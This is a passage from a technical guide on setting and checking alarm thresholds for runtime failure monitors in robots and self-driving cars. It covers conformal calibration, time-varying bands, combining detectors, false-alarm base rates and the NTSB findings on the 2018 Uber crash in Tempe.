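Both cameras stayed well within the same guarantee, but the fixed camera missed more than half the failures. It captures less of what happens at the instrument's tip, and calibration on successful runs can't reveal that.

The wrist camera's 2.5% was also slightly lucky. When the team trained the network four times from different random starts, the false alarm rate averaged 4.7%, close to the 5% expected from the ranking argument with 19 runs. Both false alarms in the main test came from the ring task, which had 20 successful test runs, so that task's rate was 10%, though this could easily be chance with so few runs.

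The detection rate depends heavily on the mix of failures in the test. The team deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by making the gripper open or by adding simulated blood to the image, and the wrist-camera monitor detected 98.7% of these. It detected 87.8% of the 90 failures that occurred on their own, which are probably a better guide to ordinary use. The alarms came only after a failure had begun, about a second later on average, which may still be soon enough to stop a robot that has dropped a needle.

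### A pouring robot: the same miss rate at different costs

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated a monitor on failing runs from a real robot arm. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and a run fails if more than five grains spill. Before each short series of movements, a network called a world model simulates the results. A second network estimates the probability of a spill at each simulated step. The score is the highest of these probabilities, and the robot stops if the score reaches the threshold.

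One version of the monitor used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. The camera can't show whether the bottle is full until rice comes out. In 50 test pours from a full bottle, the camera-only version gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The version with touch did so only once. An engineer who had set the alarm threshold at 20% because it seemed sensible would have missed most of these spills with the camera alone.

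Kim and colleagues instead used the 50 spills as a calibration set, with a tolerated miss rate of 12%. The formula gives j = 6, so the threshold was the sixth-lowest spill probability, which was 2% with the camera alone and 24% with touch added. They then tested each version on 50 pours from a full bottle and 50 from an empty one.

| Monitor | Threshold | Spills allowed, full bottle | Needless stops, empty bottle |
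|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 2% | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 24% | 14% | 40% |

Both versions allowed 7 spills in 50 pours (14%). This is slightly above the target, but the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 27% is consistent with a true rate of 12%. Calibration made up for the camera's poor predictions by lowering the threshold until the robot stopped at almost any sign of risk. This matched the miss rate achieved with the touch sensor, but the robot refused four out of five harmless pours. Anyone judging a monitor with a guaranteed miss rate should therefore also ask for its false alarm rate on ordinary runs.

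### Scoring only the errors that matter

Adding a sensor can improve a score, and so can ignoring errors that don't affect safety. A self-driving car predicts where other vehicles will go, and many of these predictions are wrong but harmless. If the car expects a nearby vehicle to stay in its lane, the error matters when that vehicle turns towards the car but not when it turns away.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor based on this distinction. The car's planner assigns each situation a cost, which is higher when, for example, another vehicle is close. The monitor takes several possible futures from the prediction network and calculates the cost of each. When the predicted moment arrives, the monitor raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all the predicted ones. A neighbouring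 vehicle that turns away lowers the cost, so it causes no alarm.

They tested the monitor on 260 driving scenarios, divided into 2,568 short stretches and labelled by hand. Only 3.5% of the stretches contained a prediction error that mattered. The cost-based monitor had a higher ROC-AUC than the four alternatives, including a time-to-collision limit and a test of how unlikely the other vehicle's movement was.

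This method ranks the actual cost within one set of predictions, so it needs no calibration runs, but its guarantees are much weaker. Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an actual cost in the top few per cent of the network's predicted distribution. Suppose the limit is the top 5%, and the monitor raises an alarm only when the actual cost is at least as high as all of 59 costs sampled from that distribution. A false alarm then requires all 59 samples to fall outside the top 5%, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. But the corresponding bound on misses is 95.2%, because the two bounds always add up to 100%. They say that this is a limit of their proof, and that the monitor had low rates of both errors in practice.

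Both bounds also apply to unusual costs, not crashes. If the prediction network has already forecast a dangerous manoeuvre, a high cost isn't an anomaly, and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm. An engineer who wants a bound on missed crashes could use a cost-based score, but would have to set its threshold using runs that failed.

### Joining several detectors

Different detectors catch different failures, so engineers often join them with "or", meaning that the system raises an alarm if any detector does. This can only reduce misses. But a normal run now has a false alarm if either detector raises one, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the two rates:

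P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

If two detectors each raise false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs, at most 10% of normal runs will have a false alarm from either detector. When each detector's rate is exactly 5%, the combined rate is 5% if their false alarms always occur in the same runs, 9.75% if their false alarms are independent, and 10% if they never occur in the same run. With 20 independent detectors at 5% each, 64% of normal runs would have at least one false alarm.

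Agia combined the consistency score with a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about images, and used it to assess from a video whether the robot was making progress. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The surgical team combined its own score with one that measures how unusual a single image is. The table gives the rates for each detector alone and for the pair.

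| Task | False alarms, each | False alarms, joined | Failures caught, each | Failures caught, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box closing (consistency score, GPT-4o) | 6%, 9% | 13% | 99%, 77% | 100% |
| Object covering (consistency score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 7%, 16% | 20% | 12%, 79% | 82% |
| Surgical tasks, wrist camera (two scores) | 2.5%, 2.5% | 3.8% | 95.6%, 61.9% | 97.2% |

In all three cases, the combined false alarm rate was a little below the sum of the two monitors' separate rates. The value of combining them depended on the task. In box closing, adding the language model roughly doubled the false alarms and caught almost no failures that the consistency score had missed. In object covering, the consistency score was nearly useless by itself, and the language model caught most of the failures. Agia claims no guarantee for either pair, because the language model gives a yes-or-no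 answer and had no calibrated threshold.

Joining detectors with "and", so that an alarm sounds only when both detect a failure, has the opposite effect. The combined false alarm rate is at most the lower of the two detectors' rates, but their miss rates can add up. When the surgical team required both cameras to agree, false alarms fell to zero, but the share of failures detected dropped from 95.6% with the wrist camera alone to 45.6%.

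One way to keep a guaranteed 5% for detectors joined with "or" is to divide the tolerated rate between them. Two detectors at 2.5% each have a combined bound of 5%, but a 2.5% bound needs at least 39 calibration runs instead of 19. If the detectors tend to raise false alarms in the same runs, the actual combined rate is well below 5%, which leaves part of the tolerated rate unused.

The other way is to calibrate the joined detector as a whole. The engineer first uses separate runs to put the scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its typical peak in normal operation. The joined score at each moment is the larger of the two scaled scores. The engineer then ranks the peaks of this joined score over the calibration runs. Nineteen calibration runs are enough for a 5% bound, however many detectors are joined, because the joined peaks already reflect how often the detectors'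 false alarms coincide.

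## Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold works poorly when the normal score changes during a run. Suppose a robot arm's score is normally about 1 while it waits and about 6 while it grasps an object, with occasional values above 9. A constant threshold has to be above 9 to keep false alarms rare. If the robot later drops the object and the score reaches 8 at a moment when 3 is normal, the monitor raises no alarm.

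A threshold that changes during a run compares each score with what is normal at that point. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations. FIPER computes two scores. The first is the error of a network trained, on successful runs only, to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. This error is larger on unfamiliar camera images. The second score measures the uncertainty of the robot's policy, which generates many possible movements for the same image. The score is low if the movements form a few tight groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and high if they scatter. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.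 The totals vary a lot during a run and are often lowest at the start.

### Building the band

The method is called functional conformal prediction, because it treats each run's score as a function of time. It has four steps:

1. From one group of successful runs, calculate the mean score m(t) and the spread s(t), such as the standard deviation, at each time t.
2. For each run i in a second group of n successful runs, find the largest standardised excess, which is the furthest the score rises above the mean, measured in spreads: eᵢ = max over t of [scoreᵢ(t) − m(t)] / s(t).
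3. Rank these n values from lowest to highest and let q be the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
4. Set the threshold at each time to λ(t) = m(t) + q · s(t).

Each run in the second group gives one number, so the rank argument for constant thresholds also applies here. The probability that a new successful run from the same source ever crosses λ(t) is at most α.

In this invented example, a task has five time steps, and the first group of runs has already supplied the mean and spread.

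| Step | Mean | Spread | One calibration run | Its excess, in spreads | Threshold | A failing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, wait | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2, reach | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3, grasp | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4, carry | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 5 | **8** |
| 5, place | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3 | **7** |

The largest excess of the calibration run shown is 1.5. Suppose the second group has nine runs, with largest excesses of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0. For α = 10%, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so q = 2.0 and each threshold is the mean plus two spreads. The failing run sets off an alarm at step 4.

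The run with an excess of 1.8 reached it while grasping, when its score was 9.6. If that is the highest score in the nine runs, a constant threshold with the same guarantee would be 9.6 and would miss this failure. But the constant threshold would catch a failure that raised the score to 9.8 during the grasp, which the changing threshold would miss.

A very small spread at one step can make the thresholds at other steps too high. If the spread while waiting were 0.01, a calibration run that scored 1.2 at that step would have an excess of 20, and the threshold for grasping could rise to 46. Setting a minimum spread in advance prevents this.

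A simpler alternative is to set a separate percentile at each step. This gives lower thresholds but doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate for the run as a whole. If each of five independent steps has a 10% false alarm rate, 41% of successful runs will have at least one false alarm.

### Why the width needs its own runs

The mean and spread should come from different runs than the width q. If the same runs supply all three, each run shifts the mean towards its own score and increases the spread wherever that score is unusual. Its excess is then smaller than that of an equally unusual new run, so the threshold is too low.

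This effect is large in small samples. With ten runs, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean of all ten, but a new run can. If the scores were normally distributed and independent at 50 time steps, at least 45% of new successful runs would cross the threshold, even with q at its highest possible value. Setting the width from ten separate runs would keep this rate below 10%. Real scores at neighbouring steps are similar, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

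Separating the runs leaves fewer for the width. FIPER had 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. If an engineer divides ten runs equally, the lowest limit on the false alarm rate that the five runs for the width can guarantee is 1 in 6. Using more than half the runs for the width makes sense, because a rough estimate of the mean and spread makes the threshold less efficient but doesn't affect the guarantee.

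Römer and colleagues kept the two groups apart but trained FIPER's first score on the same runs. They note that the guarantee strictly requires separate training runs, and suggest that using these, along with more calibration runs, might bring the false alarm rate closer to its target.

The n + 1 in step 3 matters as much here as for a constant threshold. With 20 runs and a 5% target, using n instead (called skipping the finite-sample correction) raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 4.8% to 9.5%.

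In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) monitor how objects move relative to one another. They use the uncorrected value and therefore call their error level approximate. In their tests, a setting of 5% flagged 0.2 to 3% of normal time steps, and a setting of 99% flagged 10 to 15%. They conclude that the rates don't match the settings, but the settings refer to the share of runs with at least one alarm, while the measured rates are shares of time steps. If 5% of runs cross the threshold and each stays above it for a third of its length, fewer than 2% of steps are flagged, so these figures can't show whether the calibration worked. Their main results for calibrated thresholds are averages over settings from 80 to 95%, at which most normal runs would be expected to contain a false alarm.

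### Combining accuracy and detection time

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the failures caught and the successful runs left without an alarm. It ignores when the alarm comes, so a monitor can do well by waiting until the end of the run. Römer and colleagues therefore introduced timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), which gives less credit for later alarms:

TWA = ½ × [(sum of 1 − t/T over caught failures) / (number of failures) + share of successful runs without an alarm]

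Here t is the time of the alarm and T is the longest time allowed for the task. A monitor scores 0.5 if it raises an alarm at the first step of every run, if it never raises an alarm, or if it judges every run correctly but only at the last step.

Two monitors can have similar TWA scores but very different false alarm rates. In a task where a real robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape, one monitor compared camera images with clusters of familiar ones. It caught every failure almost immediately but also raised an alarm in 70% of successful runs, and its TWA was 0.64. FIPER also caught every failure and raised false alarms in 30% of successful runs, but its alarms came later, and its TWA was 0.68.

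TWA also leaves out the last moment when the fallback could help, so an alarm just after that moment earns almost as much credit as one just before it. Anyone choosing a threshold should therefore look at the detection rate, false alarm rate and alarm times separately.

### Constant and changing thresholds compared

Römer and colleagues tested three types of threshold with FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. Real robots folded a rope and pushed a chair under a table. Many test runs had altered objects or starting positions. The results are averages over the five tasks and ten settings, with false alarm targets from 1 to 10%.

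| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | 0.61 |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 47% | 0.62 |
| Set separately at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% | 0.65 |

Compared with the constant threshold, the band caught 13 percentage points more failures and raised only 3 points more false alarms. Its alarms were no earlier on average, but each average includes only the failures that threshold caught, and the extra failures caught by the band may have been slow to develop. The thresholds set separately at each step caught the most failures and gave the earliest alarms, but they also raised false alarms in more than a third of successful runs.

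False alarms exceeded the average target of 5.5% even with the constant threshold and the band. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the altered test conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The small calibration sets probably contributed, since ten runs are too few for most of the targets tested.

Part of the changing thresholds' advantage may come from how FIPER adds up its scores. Its best results used windows of 25 and 50 steps, but chair-pushing runs lasted at most 22 steps. Neither window filled in those runs, so both scores were running totals that grew throughout the run. A constant threshold on a running total must allow for the high values at the end of normal runs, which makes it insensitive at the start. Averaging over the steps so far would remove this growth.

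The results for other scores were mixed. Römer and colleagues compared seven monitors, including FIPER and each of its two scores alone, and for each monitor chose the threshold type with the highest TWA. The constant threshold was best for four monitors, the separate thresholds for three, and the band for none. They chose the thresholds using the same test results they reported, so the TWA figures for the chosen thresholds are somewhat optimistic.

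*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a band for robot tasks that last hundreds or thousands of steps. In its monitor, also called Foresight, one network predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned movements. A second network, trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures, turns these predictions into a failure score. The band came from SAFE, the monitor that scores a policy's internal state, and from FAIL-Detect, a 2025 monitor by Xu and colleagues. FAIL-Detect learns what observations are typical of successful runs and scores how unlikely the current observation is.

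The table gives balanced accuracy, with the best version of SAFE and a band for each monitor.

| Simulated tasks | Foresight | SAFE | FAIL-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long: moving objects on a table | 94% | 88% | 82% |
| ManiSkill-Long: longer tasks, such as stacking six cubes | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K: household tasks in several rooms | 78% | 64% | 52% |

Zhang and colleagues chose α separately for each monitor and set of tasks to get the best balanced accuracy. For Foresight, α was 2% on the first two sets and 20% on the third. They describe calculating the mean, spread and width from the same runs, without the finite-sample correction. Their splits and success rates suggest that only about ten successful runs were available to calibrate the band for the cube-stacking set, so 2% isn't a guaranteed false alarm rate for that set.

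The Foresight experiments didn't include a constant threshold, but their ROC-AUC figures give some indication of how one would have performed. The figures are calculated from each run's highest score, which is equivalent to trying every constant threshold. If a constant threshold reaches a balanced accuracy of b, the ROC-AUC must be at least 2b − 1. In one test, Foresight learned from one robot policy and then monitored another, called OpenVLA. Its balanced accuracy with the band was 90%. No constant threshold could have matched that, because the ROC-AUC was 64% and would have had to be at least 80%.

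FAIL-Detect shows the opposite on the cube-stacking set. Its ROC-AUC was 71%, so some constant threshold would have had a balanced accuracy of at least 62%. With the band, balanced accuracy was 50% even at the best α, no better than guessing. Both types of threshold therefore have to be tested for each score and task, on runs outside the calibration set.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) report detection results in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* but do not compare threshold types. They scored the disagreement between two copies of a policy as they generated a movement, and set thresholds from 20 successful runs per simulated task and ten per real task. Balanced accuracy was 72%, with false alarms in 19% of successful runs, which implies that the monitor caught about 63% of failures. Together with a TWA of 0.60, these figures imply that it caught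 them on average a little before 40% of the time limit. FAIL-Detect's score had a balanced accuracy of 64% and false alarms in 42% of successful runs, which implies that it caught about 70% of failures.

### When runs do not share a clock

The band works only if every run is at the same stage of the task at a given time step. Suppose the robot in the earlier example waits one step longer and then works normally, with scores of 1, 1, 3, 6, 3 and 2. It then grasps at step 4, where the threshold is 5, so its normal grasping score of 6 causes a false alarm. Step 6 has no threshold because the calibration runs had already ended.

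Römer and colleagues found that thresholds that change during a run raised more false alarms when the robot did parts of the task in a different order or at a different pace. Including slower runs in the calibration data reduces false alarms on such runs, but it mixes grasping scores with carrying scores. The band then becomes wider and flatter and loses much of its advantage over a constant threshold.

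Combining different tasks makes this worse. In the household tests of Zhang and colleagues, successful runs took about 2,400 simulation steps to turn on a radio and 13,700 to set mousetraps. A band calibrated on both would compare the end of the radio task with an early part of the mousetrap task, so each task needs its own band.

If runs differ in pace, the engineer can set the threshold by phase, such as reaching or grasping, instead of by time. Each calibration run still has one largest excess, so the rank argument holds if the rule for recognising phases is fixed beforehand. But if the monitor mistakes a stalled grasp for ordinary waiting or carrying, it will apply the wrong threshold.

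Another option is a score that depends less on timing. Rolland and colleagues tested two scores. The one that did best overall measures how far each object is from the nearest demonstrated path, so moving slowly along the right path doesn't necessarily raise it. The other, based on predictions of where objects will go next, did better only when the robot sorted waste on a moving conveyor belt, where timing matters more.

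A monitor may also detect only that a run is taking too long. Failing robots often continue until the time limit, so a score that accumulates over the run eventually becomes high. When Römer and colleagues tested such scores, accuracy sometimes improved, but the alarms came much later. The scores worked best on tasks where failing runs lasted much longer than successful ones, which suggests they mainly measured duration.

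A band can have the same problem if its threshold stays low after most successful runs have finished. This could explain Foresight's result with OpenVLA, but Zhang and colleagues don't report alarm times, so it is impossible to tell.

An engineer can test whether a monitor does more than detect long runs by comparing it with a timer that raises an alarm when a run lasts longer than all 19 successful calibration runs. The timer's false alarm rate is also at most 5%, because a new successful run drawn independently from the same distribution has at most a 1 in 20 chance of outlasting the other 19. If the monitor detects no more failures than the timer and gives no earlier warnings, its score adds nothing useful.

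## Checking a threshold and recognising a bad one

A fair check of a threshold needs fresh runs that weren't used to train the score, choose the smoothing or set the threshold. The calibration runs can't show how well the threshold works, because the engineer chose it to suit them. Before looking at the fresh runs, the engineer fixes the definition of failure, the reaction period and the error rates that count as a pass. If the threshold fails and the engineer adjusts it, the test runs have become tuning data, and the next check needs new ones.

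### Both error rates, with their uncertainty

The test measures the false alarm rate on normal runs and the miss rate on failing runs, counting each run once. A bare percentage can mislead when there are few runs, so each rate needs a confidence interval. The table gives exact 95% intervals, which most statistics programs can calculate.

| Errors in the test | Measured rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
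|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 runs | 0% | 0 to 17% |
| 1 of 20 runs | 5% | 0.1 to 25% |
| 5 of 100 runs | 5% | 1.6 to 11% |
| 50 of 1,000 runs | 5% | 3.7 to 6.5% |

A monitor that misses one failure in 20 may therefore be missing a quarter of them.

These intervals assume independent runs. *RESCUE* tested monitors on 481 variants of ten basic robot tasks and estimated the cost of acting on the alarms. Resampling single runs gave an interval of 0.03 to 0.14 for one monitor's extra cost, while resampling whole basic tasks gave 0.02 to 0.28, more than twice as wide. An engineer whose test set contains many variants of a few scenarios should resample the scenarios.

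### Lead time against the fallback

The median lead time doesn't show how often an alarm leaves enough time for the fallback and any processing delay or human reaction time before it. Suppose these take two seconds in total, and the lead time is five seconds in 60% of failing runs and one second in the rest. The median is five seconds, but the miss rate is 40% because the one-second alarms come too late.

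An engineer can calculate the last useful moment for a car from its braking distance, but there may be no formula for a robot arm that has dropped something. *RESCUE* found it by experiment. It saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot's policy every eight or ten steps, then restarted each failed run many times from the saved states. In some restarts, the policy simply continued. In others, the robot first carried out a fixed recovery manoeuvre in which it froze, let go of any object it was gripping and pulled back.

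The number of recoverable failures depended on the response. With one policy, 66 runs failed. Continuing had at least an even chance of success from some saved state in 14 of them, and the recovery manoeuvre did in 33. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. The deadline for an alarm therefore depends on the fallback, and the engineer has to measure it again if the fallback changes.

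Alarms can be late because the task leaves little time to recover, even when the score is good. In these tests, the chance of recovery often disappeared early, and an alarm at a random moment would have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures. Comparing the monitor with random alarms on the same runs distinguishes a badly timed monitor from such a task.

### Results by condition and at nearby thresholds

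An average over all runs can hide a condition in which the monitor fails, so the engineer should report both error rates separately for each condition in the safety analysis. The number of runs to collect therefore depends on the number of conditions. A hundred failing runs spread evenly over five conditions leave only 20 for each, and a monitor that catches all 20 could still have a miss rate of 17%. If there are many conditions, one of them will probably look bad by chance. The engineer can find out whether this has happened by testing the monitor on fresh runs in that condition.

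The last part of the test is to move the threshold slightly and count the errors again. A sensible distance to move it is how much the threshold would vary with a different calibration set. To estimate this, the engineer draws a few hundred new calibration sets at random from the old one, allowing repeats within each set, and sets the threshold again on each. If the miss rate is 5% at the chosen threshold but 30% at other thresholds within that distance, the 5% is partly luck.

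A small increase in the threshold can sharply reduce the number of failures a monitor catches. On SelfOracle's published gamma fit, going from the 5% setting to the 1% setting raises the threshold by only about 16%, but in the tests the monitor then caught over a quarter fewer failures.

### Why the area under the curve can't certify a threshold

ROC-AUC is the chance that a failing case scores higher than a safe one. It depends only on how the score ranks the cases, so it stays the same however high or low the threshold is set. In tests by Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, SelfOracle's LSTM and variational autoencoder had almost the same ROC-AUC (91.5% and 92.4%), but the LSTM caught far fewer failures at the 5% setting.

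The area also gives equal weight to false alarm rates that no operator would accept. Consider two invented monitors:

- With monitor A, 80% of failures score higher than every safe case, and the other 20% look exactly like safe cases.
- With monitor B, every failure scores higher than 90% of safe cases and lower than the other 10%.

Monitors A and B both have a ROC-AUC of 90%. If the operator can tolerate false alarms in 1% of safe cases, monitor A catches 80% of failures and monitor B catches none. If the operator can tolerate false alarms in 11% of safe cases, monitor B catches all failures.

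A score can also have a high ROC-AUC because it tracks how long a run lasted rather than how dangerous it was. In the *RESCUE* experiments, all 262 failed runs reached the time limit of 220 steps, so a score that only counted the steps so far separated failed runs from successful ones perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 100%. One of the real monitors counted how long the robot's hand had stayed almost still. Its ROC-AUC was 97.9% when the team used the highest score from the whole run, but 63.7% when they used only an early part of each run.

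ROC-AUC is still useful for choosing between scores before setting a threshold. To judge the threshold itself, an assessor needs the two error rates at that value.

### How many alarms are true

Even accurate error rates don't show what the operator will experience, because that also depends on how often failures occur. At its 5% setting, for example, SelfOracle caught 77% of the windows that preceded a failure and raised false alarms in 4.6% of safe windows in normal conditions. Each window lasts about three seconds, so an hour contains about 1,200 windows, and a 4.6% rate produces about 55 false alarms.

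Now suppose that one window in 10,000 precedes a failure, or about one failure every eight hours of driving. In 10,000 windows, the monitor raises 0.77 true alarms and 460 false ones on average, so about one alarm in 600 is true. The table repeats the calculation for other settings and conditions.

| Setting and conditions | Failures caught | False alarms per hour | True alarms, if 1 window in 10,000 precedes a failure | True alarms, if 1 in 1,000,000 does |
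|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, normal | 77% | 55 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 5%, injected weather | 77% | 143 | 1 in 1,550 | 1 in 155,000 |
| 1%, normal | 56% | 2.4 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 1%, injected weather | 56% | 62 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 93,000 |

The hourly figures are approximate because they leave out any false alarm that directly followed another. The rows for normal conditions are also somewhat too favourable, because they combine false alarms from ordinary driving with a detection rate from bad weather.

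If one window in 10,000 contains a failure, the monitor can raise only one false alarm about every 11 hours for half its alarms to be true. The 5% setting raises about 600 times as many false alarms.

Whether one true alarm in 600 is acceptable depends on the response to each alarm. By the cost rule, preventing one failure justifies 600 needless stops if a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop and the fallback always works. This rate could be acceptable when an automatic system responds by easing off the accelerator, but probably not when a person has to look up and judge every alarm.

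### Measuring what the alarm changes

Error rates treat every correct alarm as a benefit, even if the system would have been safe without it or crashes anyway. Guerin and colleagues instead compare what happens with and without the monitor. Their three measures are averages over the test cases:

Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

Residual Hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

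Availability Cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

The engineer's choice of how to score safety and progress can reverse the verdict. Guerin and colleagues showed this in CARLA with a car that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian in its path. In each of 53 simulations, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The team disturbed the camera image in most of them, for example with smoke, sun flare or missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

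The monitor was scored first frame by frame, as a detector of network errors, and then by what happened to the car and the pedestrian.

| What the scoring counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network errors, by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the faulty frames and caused little disruption under the first scoring. Under the second, it prevented only half the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. The second scoring shows more disruption because an emergency stop ended the simulated drive. A false alarm in frame 30 of a 220-frame drive counts as one wrong frame under the first scoring, but it loses the remaining 190 frames of driving.

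About eight of the 53 simulations would have ended in an accident without the monitor, so "half" means about four of eight, with a 95% interval of 16 to 84%. The simulations also assumed that the car could stop within one frame and that stopping never caused harm, so a real car would probably benefit less from the monitor.

In another test, on a drone choosing an emergency landing place from a photograph, false alarms directly reduced safety. The monitor could reject landing places, and if it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when landing places were assessed individually, but about a third when the assessment was based on where the drone finally landed. For some images the Safety Gain was negative, because the monitor had rejected a good place and no other was available.

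Comparing outcomes also gives a direct way to test whether a false alarm rate is affordable. With p as the share of runs that fail, *RESCUE* derives a break-even rate that can be written as

break-even false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failing run) / (average cost of a false alarm)

where a failure without an alarm counts as a saving of zero. The response in these tests was to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. The team took one reset as the unit of cost and assumed that a typical successful run takes a tenth of that in robot time.

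The monitor that watched for a motionless hand raised an alarm in 88% of failing runs, and each of these alarms saved about 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. Each false alarm lost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to repeat a task that it would have completed. The monitor therefore had to detect about 14 failures to offset one false alarm. With 14% of runs failing, it would break even if it raised false alarms in 1.0% of successful runs. The threshold was set for a target of 5% and the measured rate was 7.25%, so ignoring the monitor would have been better. Stopping every run at step 168, without any monitor, gave almost the same result as never stopping.

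In the two main tests, no monitor was clearly better than having no monitor. When the team chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5%, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs. Responding to the same alarms with the recovery manoeuvre instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. On weakened policies, which failed more often, a *SAFE*-type monitor had a lower cost than no monitor in three of six tests.

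These failures only wasted time. If a missed failure breaks the robot or injures someone, the saving from catching each failure is far larger, so a far higher false alarm rate is acceptable. The formula still applies, but the engineer has to include that harm in the saving.

### When the threshold is too low

A threshold that is too low causes needless stops, and a stop can be dangerous, as the drone example shows. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Needless alarms are also an indirect danger when the fallback is a person, because people may stop responding to alarms that are usually false, or switch them off.

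In *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers*, Rakhshan, Pishro-Nik and colleagues (2014) calculated how often a collision warning would be a false alarm. In their scenario, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the system warns the driver if the time left to react falls below a limit. They set the limit so that the system would miss only 1% of the cases where a driver needed a warning. A single limit for the whole population then has to be 3.3 seconds, and over 60% of the warnings are false alarms. With a limit tuned to the individual driver, the share falls to 29.5%.

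The common limit also gives drivers who react quickly more reason to distrust the system, although they need it less, because a larger share of their warnings would be false. On the same assumptions, about 70% of warnings would be false for a driver who usually reacts in one second, and about 40% for one who takes two seconds.

Rakhshan and colleagues argue that drivers may start to ignore warnings that are often false, and that the warnings could then distract them and reduce safety. They also argue that drivers who rely on the system may react too late when it fails to warn them. Both claims are plausible, but the researchers didn't test either on drivers.

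If the fallback is a person who responds to alarms, the engineer should test people as well as the monitor. The test should last as long as a real shift and present alarms as often as they will occur in service, with nearly all of them false. It should measure how quickly people respond and what share of true alarms they act on. If the monitor catches 90% of failures in time but people act on only 70% of true alarms, the two together prevent at most 63% of failures.

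### When the alarm comes too late or not at all

If the threshold is too high, the monitor may raise no alarm before a failure. This is harder to notice than frequent false alarms, because a monitor that never raises an alarm looks the same as one with nothing to report. If the test includes no failing runs, the lack of alarms may encourage the operator to drive faster or remove other safeguards.

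Engineers can cause the same harm without changing the threshold if they add a delay between the alarm and the response. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
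| 5.6 | The car's radar first detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time. |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended. The car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. |
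| 0.02 | The test driver took hold of the steering wheel at 39 mph. |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The driver got no alert when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before impact.

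The delay involved a trade-off similar to that of a score threshold. It gave false alarms time to disappear, but it used up five sixths of the lead time when the alarm was true.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented this crash. According to the NTSB's braking tests, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact, so a warning at 1.2 seconds was too late. A separate rule also prevented the car from braking hard once a collision was unavoidable, even to make it less severe. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to 30–35 mph.

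The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable, because a system under development will produce false alarms. But it objected that the delay, combined with the rule against braking merely to lessen a crash, removed layers of protection. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference, so the only protection left in an emergency was an attentive driver.

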